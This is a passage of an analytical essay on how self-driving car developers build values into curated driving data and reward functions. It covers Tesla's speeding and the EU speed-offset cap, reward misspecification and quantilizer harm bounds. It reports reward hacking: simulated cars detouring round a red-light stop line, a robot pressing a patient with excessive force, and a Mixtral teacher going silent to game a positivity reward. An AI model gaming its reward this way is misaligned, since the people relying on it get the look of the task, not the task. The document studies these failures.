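A Belgian road safety group measured speed against the legal limit instead. *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the system exceeded the limit in 55 per cent of the zones tested, averaging 44 km/h. This is compatible with Tesla's study, because a car doing 44 in a 30 zone would pass Tesla's test if the car in front was doing 45. The two tests differ in whether they use the law or other drivers as the standard.

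Tesla seems to have given speeding little attention internally. In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation based on interviews with a former Tesla self-driving engineer and nine former data labellers, who had annotated good and bad driving by cars using FSD. Five of the labellers said the clips regularly showed speeding and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One recalled cars regularly going 20 to 30 mph over the limit after Tesla introduced a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max".

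These are former employees' recollections. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions. The clips show the system's driving, so they do not reveal whether Tesla removes speeding customers from the demonstrations it imitates. But if the accounts are right, somebody ranked speeding below other faults when deciding what labellers should work on, which is a trade-off between values even though nobody wrote it down as a number.

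American Tesla drivers can now choose how assertively the car drives, in modes called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max (Claims Journal, 2026). If Tesla trains these modes by labelling demonstrations, the company defines "Hurry" and customers choose only whether to use it. Tesla runs its robotaxis itself, with no customer at the wheel to choose a mode. In October 2026, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) recorded a petition, supported by three video links, alleging that the robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The agency has opened a review of the petition to decide whether to investigate.

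### How Europe arrived at 10 per cent

European regulators have mostly argued about a number in the software, with little public discussion of the training data. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that Tesla's system could exceed the speed limit in two ways. A contextual setting adapts the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. A speed offset lets the driver permit speeds up to 50 per cent above the detected limit (90 km/h on a 60 km/h road), although the car adapts to the situation and does not always drive that fast.

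Tesla justified the offset to Traficom by saying that drivers need some flexibility when the car misreads a speed limit, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom replied that the offset also allows deliberate speeding, and that drivers may well use it that way because speeding is very common in Finland.

Others objected more strongly. A spokesperson for the Swedish Transport Administration told *Claims Journal* that their understanding was that Sweden would support EU approval only if Tesla removed the speeding function, though the agency that casts Sweden's vote was still deciding. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, urged governments to reject two speed-related functions.

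In October 2026, Germany's transport ministry compromised with Tesla and accepted speeds of up to 10 per cent above the limit, on the grounds that small excesses can sometimes smooth traffic flow (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). A month later, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a cut in the maximum speed offset from 50 to 10 per cent, which Tesla had requested (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The offset now also resets to zero whenever the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default (IT之家, 2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*).

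Finland has since recognised the Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance system (Vimal, *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system*, 2026). EU member states may vote on it on 15 December 2026 (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

Under the new offset, a car may drive at up to 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, down from 45. A ministry and a company negotiated this threshold, which is public. It is a hand-specified value, but it limits the car at run time and does not affect which demonstrations Tesla selects. RDW found that the changes would not harm the car's driving, and Tesla can deliver them as a software update. So even if Tesla's network learned to speed from its drivers, the regulators could limit the car's speed without asking how Tesla curates its data.

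### Li Auto's careful owners

The Chinese carmaker Li Auto selects its demonstrations by driver. Lang Xianpeng, its vice president for smart driving research, explained the standard in an interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, published in English as KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*. The company's teams defined a high-quality driver through their own subjective evaluations of how its cars perform. Even highly skilled owners fall short if they often accelerate or brake sharply, steer suddenly or trigger automatic emergency braking. Only 3 per cent of Li Auto's 800,000 owners, about 24,000 people, met the standard. Their driving, together with data collected earlier, gave the company millions of clips.

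Keeping only 3 per cent of drivers can multiply the share of any behaviour in the training data by at most 33, assuming those drivers drive as much as everyone else. If 0.5 per cent of all approaches to stop signs end in a full stop, and the selected drivers made every one of those stops, full stops would still make up only 17 per cent of the stop-sign approaches in the training data. A company that wants its cars to stop reliably would have to select individual clips as well.

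The criteria also mostly describe smoothness. Rolling through a stop sign requires less braking than stopping at it, so a standard like Li Auto's could favour drivers who roll through. An owner who commutes through a crowded city centre has more reasons to brake sharply than one who drives on quiet suburban roads. Unless Li Auto corrects for this, its filter partly selects owners by where they drive. Lang did not say how often is too often, or whether breaking traffic laws disqualifies an owner.

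Li Auto also kept some written rules, which Lang said prevent extreme commands, such as turning the steering wheel by 180 degrees. Its map-based software had about 2 million lines of code, the version without maps had 1.2 million, and the system that learns from demonstrations had 200,000. Line counts only crudely measure how many values engineers specify, but these suggest that imitation saved Li Auto a lot of rule-writing, even with strict curation.

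### Motional's mix of hard situations

Motional, an American robotaxi developer, adjusts how cautious its cars are by changing the mix of training data. In *Why an Exceptional Coach is Needed for Autonomous Vehicles*, Major (2025), the company's chief executive, describes "curated supervised learning", in which Motional's experts adjust training to cover situations they consider risky. Drivers face such situations less than 1 per cent of the time. Major warns that a model trained on too many unexpected actions by other drivers becomes too cautious. A badly trained model may instead drive smoothly and assertively but without the caution needed to prevent accidents.

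Giving extra weight to clips with unexpected actions can change the ideal policy, even though weighting situations does not, because the unexpected action happens after the car has seen the scene. Suppose the door of a parked car swings open in one of every 1,000 passes, and engineers count that clip 50 times. The training data then show a door opening about once in 21 passes. A model that learns these odds has good reason to slow down beside every parked car, although no engineer gave it a reward for slowing down.

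Motional's experts therefore choose a point between caution and assertiveness when they set the density of hard situations. The effect of a speed cap is clear from its value, but they have to test the trained model to find out how a given density affects its driving. Major reports that larger and better datasets for the company's prediction models improved its measures of comfort by nearly 50 per cent, but she gives neither the densities nor the effect on safety. Motional also trains the car to imitate expert drivers and uses reinforcement learning in simulation, so curation is only one way it shapes the car's behaviour.

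### Waymo's Critic

Waymo has moved furthest from imitating people. The company writes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it used to rely heavily on high-quality manual driving. Its cars have now driven far more miles by themselves than people have driven for it, and it trains on those miles. An AI system called the Critic flags driving that falls short, and Waymo then generates better alternatives for the same events and trains on those too. Waymo also uses the Critic in reinforcement learning, where the car receives rewards and penalties in simulation.

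According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic evaluates safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable its braking feels. A separate onboard system checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws, and blocks any that violate them or risk a collision.

Premise 3 fits Waymo well. The company chose what the Critic should catch, and the Critic's judgements determine which driving needs correcting. Waymo has not published how the Critic weighs a jerky stop against a minor breach of traffic law. Waymo also goes beyond filtering, because it generates better alternatives to the flawed driving, and these need not match any recorded driver.

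### The human drivers in the law

Regulators have also begun to specify how well an automated car should drive compared with humans. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average human driving, because the average includes people who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones.

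The "careful and competent" standard in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes from existing law, under which courts judge dangerous driving by comparison with what they would expect of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply this standard to one incident after hearing the evidence, but an engineer who wants to use it to filter millions of clips needs to know in advance whether such a driver ever exceeds the speed limit to keep up with traffic. The Act gives a partial answer by also requiring a self-driving car to have an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction, though somebody still has to decide how low that is.

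In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027, and it invited evidence on what the safety principles should contain. The standard applies to cars that drive themselves, so it would not cover a system like Tesla's European one, which leaves the driver responsible.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, describes its careful driver in numbers. In one of its models, another car cuts in ahead, and the reference driver notices the danger once that car has moved 0.375 metres sideways from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking of 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. The guidance uses the model to separate collisions that a system should prevent from those it may not be able to prevent.

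If the other car cuts in while travelling 10 m/s slower, the reference driver covers 11.5 metres of the gap before braking, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres at full braking. An automated car should therefore avoid a collision if the gap is at least 21 metres when the danger becomes noticeable. A machine that started braking after half a second would need only 14.5 metres, but under the model an automated car does not have to brake that early.

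This reference driver is specified by hand, like a reward function, and is much easier to inspect than Musk's five-star Uber driver. It is also much narrower, since it defines how quickly the driver brakes in an emergency but not how much room to leave a cyclist or whether to wave someone through.

### Who set the values

The cases give different answers to the questions of who chose the standard, the threshold and the trade-off.

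| Choice | Standard | Threshold | Trade-off | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's five-star driver | Musk | Graders | Graders | Share of clips kept |
| Tesla's full stops | Law and regulators | Tesla | Obeying the sign comes first | Training method; share of full stops |
| Tesla's contextual speed | Tesla | Surrounding traffic | Traffic flow can outweigh the limit | How often the car speeds, and by how much |
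| Tesla's 10 per cent offset | Tesla and regulators | Tesla and regulators | Driver, up to the cap | Effect on actual speeds |
| Li Auto's careful owners | Li Auto | Li Auto | Li Auto | Cut-offs for harsh driving |
| Motional's hard situations | Motional's experts | Motional's experts | Caution against assertiveness | Densities used |
| Waymo's Critic | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Weight of each criterion |
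| Regulation 157's driver | Regulators | Regulators | None: only braking counts | Little, since the text is public |

Premise 3 is correct that somebody at each company decided what good driving is, but the companies specified far less than a complete reward function would require. Tesla's graders had a one-line description of a driver, and Li Auto's criteria cover a few kinds of harsh driving. The selected drivers supplied everything else, such as how to merge or when to let someone in.

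Engineers also seem to specify values as problems come up. Four former Tesla employees told Reuters that managers often started labelling projects after news reports or social media posts showed the system making a mistake. One such project followed reports of cars failing to stop at railway crossings. Five former employees said priorities shifted with directives from Musk and the engineers. Engineers may therefore hand-specify values for behaviours that attract publicity, such as failing to stop at a railway crossing, more than for less striking ones, such as often following cyclists too closely.

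Developers often set their most explicit values outside the demonstrations. Tesla's speed offset, Li Auto's steering rules and Waymo's onboard checks all limit what the car may do, whatever its network has learned. These limits are evidence that curated data alone don't carry a company's values. They also give critics a reason to ask why developers need written limits if imitation has already taught the car to drive well.

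### What outsiders cannot check

Companies have disclosed that they curate their demonstrations, but not enough to show how strongly. Calculating an implicit reward requires the data from before and after selection, and none of these companies has published both, so outsiders cannot do the calculation. Tesla, for example, reports in its dossier that trained operators drove almost 2 million miles in Europe to collect "Golden Manual" demonstrations for training, but the eight countries it lists account for less than half of that distance. Tesla calls the data high-quality but does not explain what instructions the operators received about speed limits or stop signs.

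Regulators see more than the public does. RDW examined Tesla's system for more than a year and a half, on a test track and on public roads. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it also analysed data from vehicles driven in Europe and collected its own. But RDW cannot disclose everything that manufacturers give it, according to EVwire. These accounts describe tests of how the car drives. Such tests can reveal a dangerous habit, but not whether it came from the drivers or from the engineers' choice of clips.

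Even Tesla's labellers saw only the clips managers assigned to them, according to Reuters, and the company restricted access to footage of near misses with pedestrians. A former labeller can describe the instructions for one project but not the final mix of clips used to train the network.

Tesla could show how its selection of clips affects speeding by publishing the share in which the driver exceeds the limit, before and after selection, for each type of road. If the share were 60 per cent both times, selection would not have changed how common speeding is in the clips. A fall to 10 per cent would mean that Tesla selects against speeding, and that the car's speeding in Brussels probably has another cause, such as the speed settings. A rise to 80 per cent would mean that Tesla's criteria for high-quality driving favour people who speed.

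## Whether a mistaken filter does less harm than a mistaken reward function

According to premise 4, imitation's advantage was that nobody had to specify values. Companies that curate driving data do specify some, and engineers will get some of them wrong. But a mistake in a filter may do less damage than the same mistake in a reward function, because a car trained on filtered data still drives roughly the way somebody drove. If so, curated imitation keeps an advantage that premise 4 leaves out.

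### Rewards that rank a crash above parking

In their 2021 review of 19 publications, Knox and colleagues also applied eight checks to the reward functions. They studied ten of the publications in detail, and nine of those gave enough information to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

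It is easy to write a reward function that mistakenly favors crashing over staying parked. Suppose a reward function gives up to 100 points in proportion to the share of the route completed and deducts 20 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway then scores 30 points, more than the zero it would score by staying parked.

The two reward functions that passed this check did badly on another, which measures how much risk a reward accepts. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The *indifference point* is the value of $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

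$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

For example, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for reaching the goal and takes off 50 for a collision. Counting only these two terms, a parked car scores 0 and the indifference point is $p = 1/3$, so driving scores better on average than parking unless more than two trips in three end in a crash. The full reward also has a penalty at every step for distance from the destination, which makes parking score even worse relative to driving.

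Knox and colleagues convert $p$ into kilometres per crash by multiplying the route length by $p/(1-p) + 0.5$. On a one-kilometre route, the 2025 reward breaks even at one crash per kilometre. To break even at one crash per 100,000 km, its crash penalty would have to be about 10 million points instead of 50.

None of the nine reward functions from 2021 required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American's. Under the strictest of them, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver would still be acceptable. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

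Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties low. A car that has just started learning crashes often, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually as the car improves.

Designers mostly adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably, as did all eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues. This probably catches spectacular failures, such as a car that circles forever to collect points for progress. But it also fits the reward to the situations the designers happened to test, and nobody knows how a car using the same reward will behave in others.

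### More recent reward functions

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found similar faults in later work. Nine publications used rewards that left out comfort entirely. Many others applied one fixed penalty to every collision, so a bump at walking pace lost as many points as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They also warn that a car stuck behind an obstacle may score better by driving into it than by waiting. If the reward function deducts 0.1 points for each second of waiting and 10 for a collision, colliding scores better than waiting more than 100 seconds.

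*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) does distinguish between victims. Its reward subtracts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and adds 25 for arriving. Counting only these terms, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist on fewer than 62.5 per cent of its trips.

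*RefineDrive* (2026) corrects the ranking of crashes and safe driving by scoring every unsafe path between 0 and 1 and every safe path between 2 and 2.75. It counts progress only for safe paths. But a risky path can still have a higher average reward than a safe one. A fast path that scores 2.75 when it is safe and 0 when it is unsafe has a higher average than a slow path that always scores 2, as long as the fast path is safe at least 73 per cent of the time.

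Other failures come from gaps in what the reward measures. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by letting copies of one policy drive among each other and learn from reward alone. The reward penalised crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to go round it through the oncoming lane. This detour accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations inspected. Most of the rest arose because the test simulator defined a violation differently.

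Sisask and colleagues left a term for stop signs out of the same reward because the map does not distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. They then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop or yield line on a side road. The cars never collided, but in 59 per cent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter.

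They want the cars to yield correctly but have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded. They suggest that the cars could learn to yield from human driving data instead. This was the original case for imitation, and it still applies to behaviour that people recognise easily but struggle to define.

Having a language model write the reward doesn't solve the problem either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it and revises the reward based on the results. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the available score, and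 human raters judged all nine unnatural.

### The same mistakes in a filter

A filter could cause a car to learn to crash only if the recordings contained crashes and the filter favoured them. Even a badly designed filter is therefore unlikely to repeat the mistake that Knox and colleagues found in seven of nine reward functions, though it can introduce other errors.

Suppose a set of driving clips includes 1,000 in which a child runs into the road. The driver brakes hard and stops in 900 of them, and swerves around the child in the other 100. A developer who wants smooth rides removes every clip in which the driver brakes harder than 3 m/s². This removes the 900, so a car trained to imitate the remaining clips swerves every time a child runs into the road.

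Now suppose another developer writes a reward that takes off 1 point for hard braking and 1,000 for hitting a child. This car brakes hard whenever swerving instead would raise the chance of hitting the child by more than 0.1 percentage points. The reward also discourages hard braking, but it weighs it against the child's safety. The mistaken filter is more dangerous in this case because it treats hard braking as unacceptable however great the risk to the child.

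This mistake is easy to make with peak acceleration or jerk. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure to help non-experts choose what to reward, and an illustrative table in the paper lists peak acceleration or jerk as a measurable stand-in for collisions. A crash produces a large peak, but so does an emergency stop that prevents one.

A filter does less harm than a reward function when engineers forget something. Knox and colleagues quote an earlier warning that leaving an attribute out of a reward "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. If the reward leaves out the gap between the car and a cyclist, a car that can save a second by passing closer will do so. A car cloned from filtered demonstrations leaves about as much room as the selected drivers did, even if the filter ignores the gap.

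How much room those drivers leave depends on whether the gap is correlated with whatever the engineers selected. Let $k$ be 1 for a kept demonstration and 0 for a dropped one, and let $c$ be any attribute that the engineers forgot. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}[c] = \mathbb{E}_0[c] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(k, c)}{q},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over all recorded driving. If the covariance is zero, the forgotten attribute keeps its human average. In the earlier example of drivers who turn without signalling, the covariance between stopping fully and failing to signal is 0.036. Dividing by 0.4 gives 0.09, which is the rise from 16 to 25 per cent.

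Because the covariance is divided by $q$, stricter filters magnify the effect of accidental correlations. If the correlation between $k$ and $c$ is $\rho$, the average of $c$ moves by $\rho\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ standard deviations. If $\rho$ is 0.1, keeping 40 per cent of the data moves the average of a forgotten attribute by 0.12 standard deviations, and keeping 0.5 per cent moves it by 1.4.

### A limit on the damage

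There is also a limit on the damage a filter can do, which holds even if the engineers have no idea what they forgot. Let $c(\tau)$ be the harm done in a demonstration $\tau$, measured so that it is never negative. A filter drops some demonstrations and makes each of the others $1/q$ times as common, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}[c] = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{\tau\ \text{kept}} p_0(\tau)\,c(\tau) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{\text{all}\ \tau} p_0(\tau)\,c(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[c]}{q}.$$

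The inequality holds because adding the dropped demonstrations back into the sum cannot reduce the total harm. A policy that faithfully imitates the kept demonstrations therefore does, on average, at most $1/q$ times as much harm as the recorded drivers.

Jessica Taylor derived this bound in 2015 for an agent she called a *quantilizer*, which ranks actions by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, giving more weight to actions that people are more likely to take. A car that clones the highest-scoring 3 per cent of human driving does much the same. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that choosing from the top 10 per cent does at most 10 times as much harm as ordinary behaviour, and choosing from the top 1 per cent at most 100 times as much. Taylor also proved that no other strategy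 with the same guarantee earns a higher expected score.

| Kept fraction | Most that average harm can rise | Shift in a forgotten attribute at a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 times | 0.12 standard deviations |
| 10% | 10 times | 0.30 standard deviations |
| 3% | 33 times | 0.57 standard deviations |
| 0.5% | 200 times | 1.41 standard deviations |

Li Auto's selection of 3 per cent of its owners thus allows up to 33 times the original harm. A filter that keeps only full stops, in a population where 0.5 per cent of drivers make them, allows up to 200 times the original harm. Harm reaches this limit only if all of it occurs in the demonstrations that the filter keeps, which is plausible for some kinds of harm. For example, if drivers expect the car ahead to roll through a stop sign, the few who stop fully might suffer nearly all the rear-end collisions there. A car that always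 stopped fully would then suffer almost 200 times as many of these collisions as the average driver.

The same rule applies to weights. If they average 1, they can multiply harm by at most the largest weight, so Qualcomm's cap of 15 limits the harm from a badly chosen weight to 15 times the original.

Even a limit of 200 is stricter than the reward functions of 2021. Knox and colleagues estimated that a drunk teenager crashes 37 times as often as teenage drivers in general. Under the most cautious reward function in their study, a car could crash at 2,000 times the drunk teenager's rate, or about 74,000 times the ordinary teenage rate, and its driving would still count as acceptable. Neither figure predicts how a car will drive, because a good reinforcement learner may crash far less often than its reward function allows, and a filtered clone will usually stay far below its limit.

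The bound also suggests how strict a filter should be. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, subtracts the worst possible hidden harm from the expected score. If ordinary driving causes hidden harm $h$, a filter that keeps a fraction $q$ of the demonstrations can cause at most $h/q$. Keeping 3 per cent instead of 40 raises this limit from $2.5h$ to about $33h$, so the expected score has to rise by at least $31h$ to justify the stricter filter. If the score barely improves, plain imitation is better.

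Choosing at random among high-scoring options also protects against errors in the score. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents that receive false rewards in some situations, as when a broken sensor reports a perfect score. An agent that seeks the highest reward will go to the situation with the broken sensor, while one that picks at random among all high-reward situations will usually choose one where the reward is real. If at most 0.1 per cent of situations are corrupt, and rewards run from 0 to 1, the random agent's average loss is at most about 0.06. The result assumes that high rewards are common and that the agent can reach any situation and stay there, which is rarely true in traffic.

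This protection is weaker when the filter is strict. Suppose a sensor fault gives 0.1 per cent of clips a perfect score. These faulty clips make up 3.3 per cent of a dataset made from the top 3 per cent of clips, but 20 per cent of one made from the top 0.5 per cent.

### What the limit doesn't cover

The bound is relative to the recorded drivers, so it guarantees little if they drive badly. If they often text at the wheel, a car that does up to 2.5 times as much harm as they do may still be unacceptable. The argument holds only if the recorded drivers rarely cause the kind of harm the engineers forgot to rule out.

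Rare disasters can also remain in the filtered data. Suppose the recorded drivers cause one fatal crash per 100 million km. Keeping 3 per cent of the driving could raise the rate to one per 3 million km and still satisfy the bound. A test drive of 100,000 km would probably not reveal the increase.

The overall kept fraction can make the guarantee look stronger than it is. A cloned car meets each kind of situation as often as it occurs in traffic, even if the filter removed most examples of it, so the limit on harm depends on the fraction of clips kept within each situation. The braking filter might keep 95 per cent of all clips but only 10 per cent of those with a child in the road. The overall fraction suggests a limit of 1.05, but harm in situations with a child in the road can rise tenfold.

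Harm can also build up over many decisions. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, a filter that raises full stops from 40 to 100 per cent makes any one stop 2.5 times as common, but a run of ten about 9,500 times as common. If each stop causes separate harm, the total expected harm is at most 2.5 times as large. If only the whole run causes harm, as when repeated stops back traffic up across a railway line, the expected harm can be about 9,500 times as large.

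The derivation also assumes that an action does the same harm however many cars do it, which can be false in traffic. Other drivers can make room when one driver in ten pushes into small gaps, but there may be nobody left to do so if a manufacturer selects those drivers and sells a million cars that behave like them.

A filter may remove human behaviour that prevents harm. *When to Use Quantilization* points out that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. For example, drivers who slow down outside a school may be protecting children the cameras can't see, and a filter that selects for steady progress would drop those drivers' demonstrations.

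The clone may also drive differently from the people it copies. Suppose that in each tenth of a second it has a 0.01 per cent chance of slipping into a position that no selected driver was in. Over a ten-minute drive, the chance that this happens at least once is 45 per cent. From then on, the recordings no longer show it what to do, and the bound doesn't apply. Filtering can make this worse. A filter for smooth driving discards clips of people who drifted towards the kerb and corrected themselves, which would have taught the car how to recover.

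*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper problem with staying close to an imitator. In practice, the divergence penalty in reward training measures the distance from a model that imitates people, not from the people themselves. An imitator trained on limited data can't rule out everything that people would never do. Suppose no driver ever goes around a lowered railway barrier, but the clone gives this a probability of 0.1 per cent. The clone is still an excellent copy, with a divergence of only 0.001 measured from the drivers to the clone. A policy that always goes around the barrier has an infinite divergence from the drivers, but its divergence from the clone is only 6.9, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

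Cohen and colleagues prove a general result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data. When something simple but unprecedented happens, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward and stays close to the imitator, however safe the human demonstrators were. More data reduces this problem extremely slowly. They remark that developers of self-driving cars face the same problem in practice, because "unprecedented road conditions occur all the time" even with enormous datasets.

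Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The model learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. It did this even though the researchers limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20. A divergence of 10 corresponds to behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers respond with repeated silence even that often. Another language model judged the original teacher better in 85 per cent of comparisons at the lower limit and 89 per cent at the higher one.

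This objection applies more to reward training that starts from a clone than to filtering. A filter selects from recorded human drives, so it can't select a drive around the barrier if no driver made one. The danger returns if the clone generates several paths and the system picks the one with the highest score, as DrivoR does, because some of those paths may be the clone's own mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a human for help when its plausible explanations of the data predict different actions from the demonstrator. With high probability, it never assigns an action a higher probability than the real demonstrator has of taking it, so staying close to the imitator is at least as safe as staying close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and a car at motorway speed can't always wait for an answer.

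### Which mistakes people can find

Written rewards are easier to inspect. Knox and colleagues found the preference for crashing with simple arithmetic, without training a car. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates this inspection. It represents the reward as a set of states and transitions, and software searches for sequences that break a stated rule, such as that other rewards must never make up for a loss of safety. Designers can then use the counterexample to correct the reward before training.

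People can also dispute the numbers in a written trade-off, whereas a filter that keeps full stops contains no such numbers. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all the outcomes of a drive in money, using figures such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of a statistical life, 11.6 million dollars. Suppose a passenger's time is worth 20 dollars an hour. A three-second stop then costs 1.7 cents and is worthwhile if it prevents at least one death per 700 million stops. A cyclists' group could dispute the value of time, or point out that the calculation ignores injuries.

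A reward function is readable in principle, but only one of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely described its reward and training setup thoroughly, and they had to ask for details of the other nine. A readable reward can also have unforeseen consequences. Sisask and colleagues wrote their red-light penalty themselves, but discovered the detour through the oncoming lane only by watching the cars. They could then trace it to the length of the stop line and propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red.

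Faults are harder to trace in a filter than in a hand-written reward. The rule "drop clips with braking above 3 m/s²" is as easy to read as a reward, but only someone with the original data can find out that the discarded clips show 900 drivers braking for a child. Learning a reward from expert driving instead does not solve this problem, since *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) lists a lack of explainability among the weaknesses of such rewards.

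Premise 4 therefore describes imitation's advantage too narrowly. Curated imitation does depend on specified values, but it keeps some protection against engineers forgetting to specify a value if the filter is mild, the drivers are reasonably safe and the clone is accurate. That protection weakens as developers select demonstrations more strictly. A written reward has no comparable protection, but outsiders have a better chance of finding its mistakes before the car is on the road.

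### Treating the specification as evidence

A car could also interpret its engineers' written reward less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants. Designers choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind, so the system infers which true objectives would have made that reward a sensible choice in those scenarios. In a new kind of situation, several objectives may fit the evidence equally well but favour different actions, in which case the system plans cautiously. In the paper's experiments, this helped reduce harmful side effects and the exploitation of badly written rewards.

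For example, engineers who tested a reward only on dry roads may have given it no term for grip. A car that takes the reward literally would treat ice as irrelevant. If the car instead treats the reward as evidence of what the engineers want, it has no evidence about what they want on ice, and it should slow down.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also treats the written reward as a first draft. A system trains on it, people compare examples of the resulting behaviour, and their preferences are used to correct the reward before the next round of training.

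The same reading would help with filters. If the engineers who dropped clips of hard braking were looking at ordinary commuter traffic, their rule is good evidence that they disliked late, inattentive braking, but poor evidence about what they wanted when a child ran into the road. To apply the rule as they meant it, the developer would have to record which clips the engineers were looking at when they wrote it, and ask them about discarded clips that look different. Sorting the discarded clips by what was in front of the car would find the 900 drivers who stopped for a child.

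## What experiments show about imitation and reward training in driving

On the standard driving tests, policies trained on written rewards, without human demonstrations, now outscore policies trained by imitation and sometimes outscore the recorded human drivers too. However, engineers also wrote the scoring formulas for these tests, and the formulas share most of their terms with the rewards. Curating demonstrations has helped only some of the time in controlled experiments.

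### Driving learned from rewards alone

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which up to 150 road users at a time try to reach their destinations. Copies of a single policy control all of them, which is called *self-play*. The Apple team trained the policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without any human driving data.

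Xiaomi's engineers also used reinforcement learning for DriveRL, the policy that serves as the teacher in *DriveZero*. Their simulator takes its starting scenes and goals from real recordings, but DriveRL never copies what the human did next. The two rewards have these terms:

| Term | GIGAFLOW | DriveRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | +1 | +0.5 |
| Collision | −(0 to 3), and a further −0.1 per m/s of speed | −1 |
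| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) | −2, adjusted for speed |
| Comfort | −(0 to 0.1) per limit exceeded | Soft score |
| Lane keeping | Small rewards and penalties | Three soft scores |
| Speed | Small reward for moving forward | Soft score for not speeding |
| Coming close to a collision | None | Soft score |
| Red lights | Penalty | None |
| Other | Penalties for reversing and for time taken | None |

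Each soft score $q$ lies between 0 and 1, and DriveRL's reward multiplies all six together at every step:

$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big).$$

Here $h_t$ is the penalty for a collision or for leaving the road, $d_t$ is 1 if that ends the run, $g_t$ is the bonus for reaching the goal, and a run lasts at most 110 steps. The scores are multiplied, so a car can't make up for a jerky ride by keeping perfectly to its lane, and six scores of 0.9 give a product of only 0.53.

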